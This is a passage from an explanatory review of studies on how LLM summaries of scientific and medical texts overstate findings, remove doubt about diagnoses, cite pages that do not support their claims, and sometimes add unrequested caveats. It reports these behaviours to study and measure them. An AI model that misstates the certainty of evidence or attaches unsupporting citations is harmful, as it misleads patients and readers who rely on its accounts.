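Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, an essay on Substack, accepts the counts but disputes their meaning. He argues that an abstract is the most cautious part of a paper, written to be brief and defensible. Discussion sections routinely go further because they explain what the results might mean, and readers expect a summary to do some of this too. If so, a model scored against the abstract will look biased whenever it provides the interpretation its readers want. Grawitch adds that the scoring cannot distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference, and that the study's own discussion of the risks to society goes beyond its narrow comparison.

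He is right that the study measures agreement with a text and cannot show which of the broader claims were unjustified. His premise about abstracts is weaker, because Thelwall found that abstracts often state the main result more strongly than discussion sections do. The models also made broader claims when their summaries were compared with full articles. Peters and Chin-Yee answer the charge of mismatched genres by arguing that abstracts are themselves summaries written by people, so a summary of one has little reason to claim more. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee acknowledges that scientists overgeneralise too, but Peters replies that many of the original articles contained no problematic generalisations and the models introduced them when summarising.

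The models in the study are now old, and nobody seems to have published a full rerun on 2026 models. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on the article that reports it, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the shifts did not reliably appear. He calls this anecdotal. The article is also a poor test case because its abstract states the main conclusion in the present tense, and under the study's rules a summary of an already generalised source cannot count as an overgeneralisation.

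Three other studies cover newer models, though none counts changes of scope in the same way. Liu and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate human summaries and summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models without knowing which was which. Depending on the model and the material, the workers ranked the human summary higher in 66% to 90% of comparisons. They sometimes rated the models' text as equal or better for flow, but they rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for faithfulness and informativeness on a five-point scale. The gap grew when the researchers used newly written human summaries that no model could have seen in training. A low faithfulness rating can reflect an invented detail as easily as a missing condition, so these results support the general worry about models more than the specific claim about scope.

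The most favourable results for LLMs come from a narrower task than summarising. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared LLMs' answers to set questions about papers on microbes and cancer with experts' answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no hallucinations or distortions in 75 answers each. A smaller model, GPT-5 Nano, produced seven, some of which affected its judgement of how strong the evidence was. But GPT-5 left out something the experts had included in 67 of its 75 answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 68. The counts don't show whether those omissions changed the scope of a finding. The result suggests that a strong model stays closer to the paper when asked a specific question than when given an open request for a summary.

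LLMs tend to add recommendations when the task invites them. In *Sci2Pol* (2025), LLMs that turned scientific papers into briefs for policymakers often added speculative recommendations that went beyond the study. When asked to check claims against a paper, they also often marked overstated claims as fully supported. The older models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested rarely added recommendations, but they were summarising abstracts for no specified audience.

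### Press releases and news stories

Few members of the public read *NEJM Journal Watch*. They are more likely to learn about new research from the news, and many news stories begin as press releases. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading UK universities in 2011 with the papers they announced and with 668 resulting news stories. They used each paper's claims as the baseline, whether or not those claims were justified, much as Peters and Chin-Yee did later.

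They looked for advice more direct than the paper's, causal claims stronger than the paper's when the study had found only a correlation, and results from animals or cells presented as if they applied to people. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the analysis with press releases from the same universities in 2014 and 2015. Each percentage below refers only to the releases or stories where that kind of exaggeration was possible.

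| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases, 2011 | Press releases, 2014–15 | News after an exaggerated release, 2011 | Same, 2014–15 | News after an unexaggerated release, 2011 | Same, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 51% | 58% | 49% | 17% | 60% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 27% | 81% | 82% | 18% | 16% |
| Animals or cells to people | 36% | 21% | 86% | 72% | 10% | 9% |

Journalists mostly exaggerated causal claims and animal research when the press release had already done so. The same team found broadly similar results in 534 press releases from journals, which it collected for *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*. These are correlations, and a press officer and a journalist might independently overstate a dramatic topic. Still, much of the exaggeration usually blamed on reporters seems to start in the press releases.

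The replication did not find the link for advice, and Bratton and colleagues think this was because of how advice was scored. If a study links chocolate with a lower risk of disease, a press officer may sensibly add a warning not to eat too much of it, but the scoring counts the warning as exaggeration because it was not in the paper. The researchers attribute the fall in animal-to-human claims to an agreement among UK institutions to be open about animal research. Some of the earlier exaggeration may have been an effort to avoid mentioning animal laboratories.

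The rate of overstatement measured in human summaries, like the rate for models, depends heavily on what counts as an overstatement. Readers do not consistently treat "might cause" as stronger than "is linked to". When researchers stopped counting such differences, the share of 2011 press releases that overstated a causal claim fell from 33% to 19%. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) used the more lenient definition and found a rate of 28% in the first half of 2014 and 13% in the first half of 2015, after Sumner's paper had drawn attention to the problem. The drop between 2014 and 2015 may be due to chance, but it shows that press offices can write an appealing release without exaggerating.

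The papers themselves sometimes overstate their findings too. An estimated 40% of the 168 correlational papers in that sample already contained causal claims. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* cites an analysis of the 50 health studies shared most online, in which reviewers judged that 34% of the papers and 48% of the media articles overstated the evidence for cause and effect.

Press offices exaggerated in roughly a third of cases, while ChatGPT-4o broadened the claims of 48% of medical abstracts and DeepSeek broadened 29%. These rates cannot be compared because the errors they count differ in severity. A press release that presents a mouse study as a human cure distorts the findings far more than an LLM summary that changes "was" to "is".

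Advice is the closest thing the two studies have to a shared measure. In Sumner's sample, 85 of the 462 press releases (18%) gave more direct advice than the paper. The older LLMs added a recommendation to at most 5% of their summaries, whichever prompt they received. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because press releases are longer and have a different purpose, and the two teams defined advice differently. Still, the LLMs overstated less than the human writers on this measure, the reverse of the result in the comparison with *NEJM Journal Watch*. Summaries by the models tested in 2024 and 2025 mostly claimed more than those by careful experts, but it is unknown whether they claimed more than a university press office would have. Answering that would require scoring press releases, news stories and LLM summaries of the same papers by the same rules, and Peters and Chin-Yee call for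 work of this kind.

### What readers take from the wording

Much of the overgeneralisation score matters to people only if they notice the difference between "reduced" and "reduces". Peters and colleagues tested whether they do in their 2026 study of generics. The 432 participants were 192 laypeople with at most a bachelor's degree and 240 people with higher degrees, mostly psychologists and biomedical researchers. Each person read 18 one-sentence findings. Six were bare generics, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", six were in the past tense and six had a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). Different people saw different versions of the same finding. They rated how widely each finding applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to follow it up or use it. The researchers also ran ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 through the task 50 times each.

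The table shows differences in points on five-point scales. The two rows on wording average over all raters, including the LLMs. The other rows compare ratings of generics with laypeople's ratings of them.

| Comparison | Applies widely | Credible | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense instead of generic | −0.36 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hedged instead of generic | −0.30 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
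| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

Wording changed the breadth ratings by about a third of a point and the other ratings by much less. Individual raters varied much more than that. Wording, expertise, field and native language together explained about 8% of the variation in the breadth ratings.

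Several of the team's preregistered predictions failed. People found past-tense findings slightly more credible than generics, which the team had expected to score highest on all three scales, so writers apparently don't lose trust by keeping the past tense. LLMs gave the highest ratings, although laypeople had been expected to rate higher than both scientists and LLMs. Psychologists' breadth ratings fell by about half a point more than laypeople's when a generic became a past-tense statement, even though the team had predicted that changes in wording would affect scientists least.

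That last result complicates the case against AI summaries, because the readers most sensitive to the tense of a finding are specialists, who are also best placed to look up the study. Laypeople distinguished less between the two tenses, and Peters and colleagues warn that writing in the past tense may not reliably stop them from overgeneralising. For a lay reader, a summary that keeps "improved" but drops the 26 weeks may be little better than one that also changes the verb.

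The ratings are limited evidence of harm. Participants, nearly all from Western countries, saw isolated sentences and did not have to make any decisions about treatment. They may have rated a sentence as broad because it sounded broad, without believing that the result holds for everyone. The team also pooled "might" with "the study suggests", although participants treated the two very differently in their written comments, and many dismissed "might" as almost meaningless.

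Readers are also unlikely to be more sceptical of AI text, because they often cannot recognise it. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, showed 69 people with a background in machine learning different versions of research abstracts from their field. The participants could not reliably tell which ones a model had written or edited, though they were confident in their guesses. They rated human abstracts polished by the model highest and abstracts written entirely by the model lowest. The study used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, so text from current systems is probably harder to spot.

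Finally, Peters and colleagues asked how best to report a statistically significant finding of medium size. Among the people who chose a wording, 64% preferred "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% chose the generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment." Many called the generic overconfident. ChatGPT-5 chose it in 26 of its 50 runs, often on the grounds that it was direct and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose it twice.

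## Whether AI rewriting removes expressions of doubt

Peters and Chin-Yee's score doesn't account for hedges, so "this drug may reduce heart attacks" and "this drug reduces heart attacks" get the same score for breadth. A doctor would read them very differently, because the first leaves open the possibility that the drug does nothing.

Belem and colleagues had five LLMs rewrite single sentences. The sentences were 397 findings from papers in fields such as biology, psychology and computer science, and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Half of the X-ray sentences came from a group that expressed doubt and half from a group that did not. The models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote each scientific finding in the style of a *New York Times* journalist and each X-ray sentence in simpler language for patients. GPT-5.4 mini, which was not one of the five, then judged whether the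 original or the rewrite sounded more certain, without knowing which was which. It agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with each other, though their agreement was low.

The first four columns of figures show the percentage of rewrites that sounded more or less certain than the source. The last two show how many rewrites sounded more certain for every one that sounded less certain.

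| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified | Up per down, science | Up per down, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
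| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Some changes are easy to miss. Researchers wrote that the culture of a medical specialty and the influence of peers "appears to be" important when doctors choose antibiotics, but Claude Haiku wrote that the decision "is heavily influenced" by them. Another team suggested that the happiness of having a child "may be strongest" at first, and Gemini wrote that it "is strongest". The news style led to bolder changes. A sentence that began "These studies provide evidence that" became "Scientists have discovered that" in Claude's version. GPT-5.4 nano kept the original phrase, and it generally kept the researchers' verbs.

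The 75% figure for news style includes any shift in certainty the judge could detect, and most of these shifts were slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs in which one version was clearly more certain, the rate fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%, depending on the model. Four of the five models still made clear shifts towards more certainty 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as towards less.

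The instructions may also have raised the rates for scientific paraphrases. The prompt told the models to avoid copying phrases from the source, so they had to replace expressions such as "appears to be", and few synonyms carry exactly the same degree of doubt. The radiology paraphrase prompt had no such rule, which could be one reason the models changed fewer of those sentences. The prompt for simplifying radiology sentences asked the models to preserve all the clinical information and add no interpretation, and four of the five models did better with it than when paraphrasing.

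### Which way certainty moves

As with overgeneralisation, shifts in certainty that mostly go in one direction matter more than random ones. Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty more often than they lowered it on both kinds of text. In news-style text, Claude raised certainty for 49.6% of findings and lowered it for about 25%.

The other two models, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama, raised and lowered the certainty of scientific findings about equally often. On radiology sentences, GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, which made it the most one-sided of all the models, while Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it. Balance on one kind of text is therefore a poor guide to how a model will treat another. A balanced model can also be inaccurate, since Llama changed the certainty of 64% of the scientific findings it paraphrased, the highest rate for that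 task.

An imbalance can also arise without any preference for confident language. A heavily hedged sentence can hardly become less certain (a floor effect), and flat statements have the opposite limit (a ceiling effect). If most of the source sentences had been tentative, any model that altered sentences at random would have increased certainty more often than it reduced it.

To check for this, Belem and colleagues ranked the source sentences by certainty and compared the lowest quarter with the highest. Because the two groups were the same size, a model with no bias in either direction should have raised the certainty of tentative sentences about as often as it lowered the certainty of confident ones. On scientific findings, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the tentative sentences but lowered it for only 20% to 50% of the confident ones. On radiology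 sentences, the models generally raised certainty in 25% to 30% of the tentative group and lowered it in fewer than 16% of the confident group. Llama was the exception in both fields, lowering the certainty of confident sentences at least as often as it raised that of tentative ones.

However, sentences in groups of equal size do not necessarily have equal room to change. A sentence with three hedges may be further from a neutral tone than a plain statement of fact, in which case a model that rewrote everything in the same neutral tone would change the tentative sentence more noticeably. Stronger evidence is that Claude and Gemini raised the certainty of about a fifth of the scientific sentences that were already in the most confident group. In one sentence that expressed hardly any doubt, researchers said they "provide sound evidence" of a relationship between early hardship and violent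 aggression, and Gemini strengthened this to say that the findings "demonstrate a clear link".

Shortening explains part of the imbalance. "May" and "the evidence suggests" are easy to cut, and shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain. But even when a news rewrite was within one word of the original's length, several models raised the finding's certainty roughly 45% to 55% of the time. Spitale and Germani's advice to leave enough room for a finding's conditions would not have prevented these changes, because the rewrites already had room for the doubt.

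### Journalists on the same measure

Each of the 397 findings came with a sentence from a real news story about it, so Belem and colleagues could use the same judge to assess the journalists' sentences. The journalists had changed the certainty of 23.9% of the findings, while the five models, asked to write like journalists, changed between 44.3% and 75.3%.

At face value, even the most careful model altered certainty nearly twice as often as journalists did. The researchers rightly describe the figure as a rough check on size, not a controlled comparison. The journalists were writing whole stories rather than rewriting a single sentence on request. They may have read the paper or interviewed its authors, and their editors had their own aims. A journalist could also have put the doubt in the next sentence, which this test did not check.

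The choice of pairs probably also favoured the journalists. The researchers kept only pairs that people had rated as close matches in content, which would tend to exclude reporters' freest rewrites, but they did not filter the models' sentences this way. The published human rate also combines upward and downward shifts in certainty, so it is unclear whether journalists shifted towards certainty as much as the models did.

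The result weakens the defence that the models merely reproduce the habits of science journalism. If they were copying the average news sentence in this collection, they should have changed certainty about as often as it did. Journalistic style also cannot explain the changes in the paraphrases, because nobody asked the models to write those like a newspaper. A fair test would give writers and models the same findings and the same instructions, which Belem and colleagues leave for future work.

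### Whole abstracts

People rarely ask a chatbot to rewrite one sentence, so Belem and colleagues gave the same five models 500 complete abstracts. They chose abstracts from 2020 so that the text would be human-written. The abstracts covered psychology, health sciences, biology, biomedical and clinical research, and earth and environmental sciences. The models paraphrased each one at about its original length and also summarised it in a single sentence, as someone might for a literature review. The judge matched claims in the new text with claims in the abstract and compared their certainty.

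Between 15.0% and 24.8% of the matched claims changed in certainty, far fewer than in the single-sentence tests. But the changes were much more one-sided, and upward shifts were 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as downward ones. Claude Haiku raised the certainty of 21.0% of claims and lowered it for only about 2%. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama, which had been balanced on single scientific sentences, made more than three upward shifts for each downward one. The published rates pool the paraphrases with the one-sentence summaries, so we can't tell how much of this came from compression.

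This part of the measure is less well validated. Human raters had checked the judge's decisions on single sentences, but no comparable study checked how it matched claims across whole texts. For radiology reports, the team tried the judge on 160 pairs of sentences whose certainty it had deliberately kept, raised or lowered. It also used these pairs to refine the judge's instructions, so they could not serve as an independent test. The team did not run even this check on the judge for abstracts. The measure also omits any finding that the model left out, because there is nothing to match it with, so a summary could drop the most doubtful result in a paper and still score well.

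*SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedges such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" became 22.8% rarer in machine-learning abstracts after LLMs came into use, falling from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The frequency of assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" barely changed. Researchers polishing their abstracts with LLMs that delete hedges could explain this pattern, but so could a change in the field's topics or standards, because the abstracts before and after are by different people about different work. If LLMs were responsible, an AI-written summary could match a recent abstract and still pass on certainty that another model had introduced.

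Counting hedging words also measures doubt only roughly. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), compressing the transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos about health removed more conversational hedges than it added formal ones. Some of the removed hedges may have expressed real doubt about a treatment, but others may have been only a speaker's hesitation on camera, which a good summary should leave out.

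### Doubt about a diagnosis

Medical records are a useful place to study hedges because doctors act on them. "Possible pneumonia" may lead to another scan, and "pneumonia" to immediate treatment. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, built a test from 1,200 hospital documents, including discharge notes, radiology reports and pathology reports. In these they marked 9,184 expressions that show how sure the writer was about a condition, and sorted them into five levels:

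| Level | Typical wording | Number marked |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no evidence of", "denies" | 3,233 |
| Probably present | "likely", "suspicious for" | 2,147 |
| Possibly present | "may represent", "cannot exclude" | 2,631 |
| Undetermined | "unclear", "difficult to assess" | 467 |
| Named only as something to check | "rule out", "workup for" | 706 |

Three models, GPT-OSS 120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, summarised each document for the next doctor and rewrote it for the patient. When given only a basic request, they mentioned between 33% and 55% of the conditions marked as uncertain. When they mentioned a condition, they kept the original level of certainty in 33.6% to 45.6% of cases. In 37.9% to 45.0%, they removed the marker of uncertainty and presented the condition as definite. They added doubt in only 1.3% to 2.2%.

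Of every 100 conditions marked in the records, Claude's versions for patients mentioned about 33. About 11 of those had the right level of certainty and 15 had become definite statements. The rest had changed to another level of certainty or fell outside the published categories. All three models did worse when writing for patients than when writing for doctors, although patients are less able to notice that the word "possible" has been dropped.

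Misunderstanding does not fully explain the models' errors. When Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash short extracts and asked it to name the level of certainty, it was right 78.4% of the time. It was nearly always right about conditions that were certainly absent and least accurate about those that were "possible". Explicit instructions to preserve uncertainty also improved the summaries, but many errors remained.

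The finding that fewer than half of the surviving expressions kept their level is less precise than it looks. More than a third of the marked expressions are firm denials, such as "no evidence of pneumonia", which contain no doubt that a model could remove, and the published rates do not separate them from the rest. The expressions were also extracted automatically, using a set of rules. Two authors with medical backgrounds checked 891 of them and found 82% correct, so about 18% of the benchmark's entries may contain a mistake.

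The documents are also patient records, not research findings. The benchmark shows that LLMs can delete doubt from text where that doubt has practical consequences, but it does not measure how often they do so when summarizing science.

Even for patient records, the rate depends on what researchers count. Belem and colleagues found that models, including the same Claude Haiku 4.5, changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of sentences in complete X-ray findings. The two results are closer than they seem because most sentences in an X-ray report describe what is visible. The reports averaged about six sentences. If one sentence in six contained a hedge and a model strengthened the claim a quarter of the time, only about 4% of all sentences would change. Du and colleagues looked only at marked expressions, so plain descriptions did not lower their rates. They also tested summaries, which cut far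 more text than paraphrases do.

### Confident answers from weak evidence

In all these tests, the source text already expressed doubt, and the model only had to keep it. But an AI answer about a treatment may draw on several studies that each report a result with reasonable confidence. The model then has to add the doubt itself, which requires detecting that the trials were small, poorly run or in conflict.

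In a systematic review, experts collect and weigh all the studies on a question. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, turned the conclusions of 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 questions. They gave 25 LLMs the studies behind each conclusion, as full papers where freely available and otherwise as abstracts. The models had to say whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with one treatment than with another, or choose "insufficient data" or "uncertain effect". "Uncertain effect" was the right answer when the reviewers had analysed the results but could not draw a firm conclusion.

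The best model, DeepSeek V3, agreed with the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on 60.4%. Three doctors who had no connection with the project averaged 72% on samples of 20 questions, spending about ten minutes on each. The models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect", because they tended to pick a firmer answer that looked plausible.

One question was whether starting HIV treatment early raises the risk of an immune reaction in people with a fungal infection called cryptococcosis. One study had found no significant difference and another a significantly higher risk. A model answered that the risk was higher. The Cochrane reviewers had called the effect uncertain for reasons that a study's main result does not show. There were very few cases, the estimates were imprecise, and the people diagnosing the reaction knew which treatment each patient had received.

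The models also agreed with the reviewers less often as the reviewers' rating of the evidence fell. So they mostly did not become suitably cautious when the evidence was weak, and Polzak and colleagues say they lack "scientific skepticism". That phrase fits the results on "uncertain effect" better than the general decline in accuracy. The question writers recorded both "reduces" and "may reduce" as "lower", so a model that answered "lower" from poor evidence could be right, and the test would not show whether it would have added "may" in an ordinary answer. Weak evidence also makes questions harder for everyone, and the three doctors agreed with each other only moderately.

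Some errors added doubt that the reviewers had not expressed. Three trials had compared a device that closes a small hole in the heart with drug treatment for preventing strokes. None found a significant benefit in its main analysis, and the reviewers concluded that there was no difference. Most of the other models answered correctly, but DeepSeek V3 identified a benefit in one trial's secondary analyses and answered "uncertain effect". It responded to the conflicting results without weighing which was more reliable.

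The newest of these models date from 2025, and a test with five fixed answers differs greatly from a chatbot's conversation with a patient. But the test reveals a problem that comparing a summary with its source cannot detect. An AI answer could report each study accurately, with all its hedges, and still leave the reader too confident about what the studies show together.

### When models add doubt

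Too much doubt can also mislead. A summary saying that dulaglutide "might possibly help" with blood sugar would understate the trial's clear result, and a family might turn down a useful treatment. Belem and colleagues found many shifts of this kind, usually slight. For example, researchers wrote of the "remarkable efficacy" of a way of delivering drugs to ovarian tumours, and Claude Haiku's news version said only that it "shows promise". Claude's wording is less certain than the source, though some readers may prefer it because the researchers had tested the method on tumours grown in chicken eggs.

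Newer models can add much more doubt when users ask them to check a text. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers written before ChatGPT existed and asked 12 LLMs to revise each paragraph to hold up under peer review. Another model then counted the "ungrounded" qualifications, those with no basis in the paragraph, and recorded how each original claim had changed. It counted a claim as softened if the LLM weakened it or limited it to the conditions tested, and as retracted if the LLM wrote that it did not hold as originally stated.

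| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, results paragraphs | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.30 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.04 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.18 | 17% | 1.0% |

The rise is steep among OpenAI's models, and GPT-6 Astra retracted at least one claim in about 40% of the paragraphs that analysed results. In one case, it replaced the authors' conclusion with the statement that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification".

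The wording of the request mattered as much as the model. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, no model, not even GPT-6 Astra, added more qualifications than the originals contained. Extra qualifications appeared when the prompt mentioned reviewers, and were most common when it told the model to address a reviewer's likely concerns. When asked for a "scientifically accurate" paragraph, with no mention of review, GPT-6 Astra produced about 80% as many qualifications as it did with the standard peer-review request. A chatbot may therefore understate doubt when asked to tidy up a paragraph and overstate it when asked to make sure the paragraph is right.

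Two PhD students compared GPT-6 Astra's revisions with the full papers and found that most of its retractions corrected claims or explanations that the authors had overstated. However, most of the extra qualifications they checked added nothing new for a careful reader. The model had only one paragraph from each paper, so it could not check whether the authors had dealt with a problem elsewhere.

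The first experiment tested how models revise papers for reviewers, not how they summarise them for the public, and it used only computer science papers. In a second experiment, slightly closer to summarising, the models wrote paragraphs from a list of a paper's methods and results, including the unfavourable ones. The prompt named a leading conference but did not mention review. Most models added few ungrounded qualifications, but GPT-6 Astra put at least one in every discussion paragraph. No study yet shows whether it does the same when someone uploads a medical paper and asks for the main point.

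Extra doubt has drawbacks for readers even when every sentence is defensible. In a small study by Liao and colleagues, people found the rewrites that addressed reviewers' concerns harder to read and thought the authors sounded less sure of themselves. AI reviewers gave the same rewrites higher scores, and lowered those scores when the researchers removed only the qualifications. If authors write with one model and journals screen with another, papers could accumulate caveats that human readers didn't ask for.

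A single hedge does much less harm. In the survey by Peters and colleagues, hedged findings seemed only slightly less credible than generics, which is acceptable when the doubt is real. Invented qualifications look the same as the researchers' own, so a reader who finds four in one paragraph cannot tell which reflects a weakness in the study without opening the paper.

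## Whether the cited sources support what AI summaries say

AI search tools attach links to their answers, so readers can look up what a short answer leaves out. But this only works if the linked page supports the sentence that cites it.

### How citations go wrong

A citation can fail in at least five ways, and some are much harder to notice than others.

- The source does not exist. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on AI-written patient information, describes LLMs that cited articles and books nobody had written.
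- The source is real but off the topic. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), an announcement from the Allen Institute for AI, lists irrelevant citations among the common faults of general-purpose AI tools when researchers ask for evidence.
- The source is on the topic but does not support the sentence. A parent asked Google whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The AI Overview, the generated answer above Google's search results, told her to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited gave that instruction. The case comes from Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*
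- The source supports only a weaker claim. LLaMA's sentence calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" would fail in this way if a chatbot linked it to the trial abstract, which reports that two doses beat a placebo over 26 weeks.
- One study's result appears as a consensus. In the HIV example from Polzak and colleagues, a model reported a higher risk that only one of the two studies had found. A link to that study would have looked perfectly sound.

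Software can often catch an invented source by trying to open it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses are invented. A real source that is on topic but doesn't support the claim is harder to catch. ChemCrow, an AI agent for chemists, planned correct syntheses but credited the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), which describes the case, attributes the error to the way retrieval works. A search system finds text that resembles the claim, but that text may not be evidence for it.

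A false consensus is even harder to catch, because the cited page does support the sentence and the problem is the studies the answer leaves out. Asking a second chatbot may not help. In *When fluency outpaces provenance*, Peng and Feng (2026) point out that two AI answers can agree because both drew on the same pages, but note that there is little direct evidence of how often this happens with health questions.

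### Research agents

A deep research agent is an LLM that runs many web searches on its own and then writes a long report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write such reports to answer questions from a set of 130 on varied topics. A program split each report into sentences, matched them with their links and opened every link. An LLM judge then checked whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence citing it, and whether it supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. A sentence failed the second test if the page contradicted it or did not mention the fact, or if the judge's verdict was uncertain.

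For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were relevant. The cited pages supported the models' claims far less often, with support ranging from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer versions were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2. The other three models, all open, often failed to produce a report with citations. When they succeeded, support ranged from 24% to 51%.

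Spitale and Germani attribute the 94%, 80% and 39–77% figures to all 14 models, but the abstract of the paper they cite gives them only for the commercial ones. The mistake is easy to make because the abstract gives the total number of models one sentence earlier. It is a small example of people, rather than AI, citing a source for a broader claim than it supports.

Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make for each report.

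| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6, claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude. The abstract gives the average, "approximately 42%", which describes neither model well. Over the same range, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were relevant, so a reader who checked only those two things would have missed the drop in support.

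The researchers attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model given more pages confuses which page contained which fact. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Another possible explanation is that an agent limited to two calls writes a shorter report with easier facts. The paper also does not state how many claims each percentage is based on.

The scoring may also have been harsh. When a link came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every uncited sentence before it, even those the link wasn't meant to cover. The team checked 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand to calibrate it, but doesn't report how often they agreed with it. Other tests have produced much better figures. DeepResearch Bench, which supplied some of the questions, has its own measure of source support, on which systems scored between 78% (OpenAI's Deep Research) and 94% (Claude with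 search). The size of the problem therefore depends on the questions and the scoring rules. The gap between relevance and support is more informative, because Onweller and colleagues measured both on the same sentences.

### Google's AI Overviews

Far more people see Google's AI Overviews than research agents' reports. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and 7,583 of them produced an Overview. They used an LLM, Grok 4.1 Fast, to divide the Overviews into separate claims and compare 98,020 of those claims with the full text of the pages cited.

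Grok judged 11.0% of the claims unsupported. For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page mentioned the claim; for 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it; and for 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other. One contradicted claim was that Artemis II "orbits the Moon". According to the cited source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Two people rechecked 100 of Grok's verdicts and agreed with 98.

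The true share of unsupported claims could be lower because the researchers did not read social media posts or videos, which many Overviews cite, and weather pages had often changed by the time the software saved them. If every doubtful claim in an Overview that cited social media or video were supported by those posts or videos, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%.

The share of unsupported claims could also be higher, because Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported even when the pages backed it only loosely or by inference. Such claims made up another 4.4%. Their scheme also has no category for claims that are broader than their sources, so a statement that a treatment "is effective" might well count as supported even if the cited trial lasted only 26 weeks. The disagreement category comes closest of anything in these studies to measuring false consensus, but it can detect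 a conflict only if the Overview cites both sides.

Health had the best result of the 19 topics Xu and colleagues examined, with 94.8% of claims supported. They suggest that Google may apply stricter rules to subjects where errors are dangerous. But the figure comes from only 74 Overviews, and the searches were health topics trending that spring, which may have little in common with what worried patients search for.

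Agnoli and colleagues tested questions closer to those a patient would ask. In September 2026 they entered 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, into Google, and 96.4% of them produced an Overview. Using a classifier called HallOumi, they found that the cited pages supported only 47.1% of the statements it could check. HallOumi was stricter than human coders, who judged 67 of a sample of 100 statements to be supported, compared with HallOumi's 54. After correcting for this, the team estimated that 56.7% were supported, with a wide margin of error (45% to 69%). A further fifth of all statements in the Overviews were factual claims with no citation.

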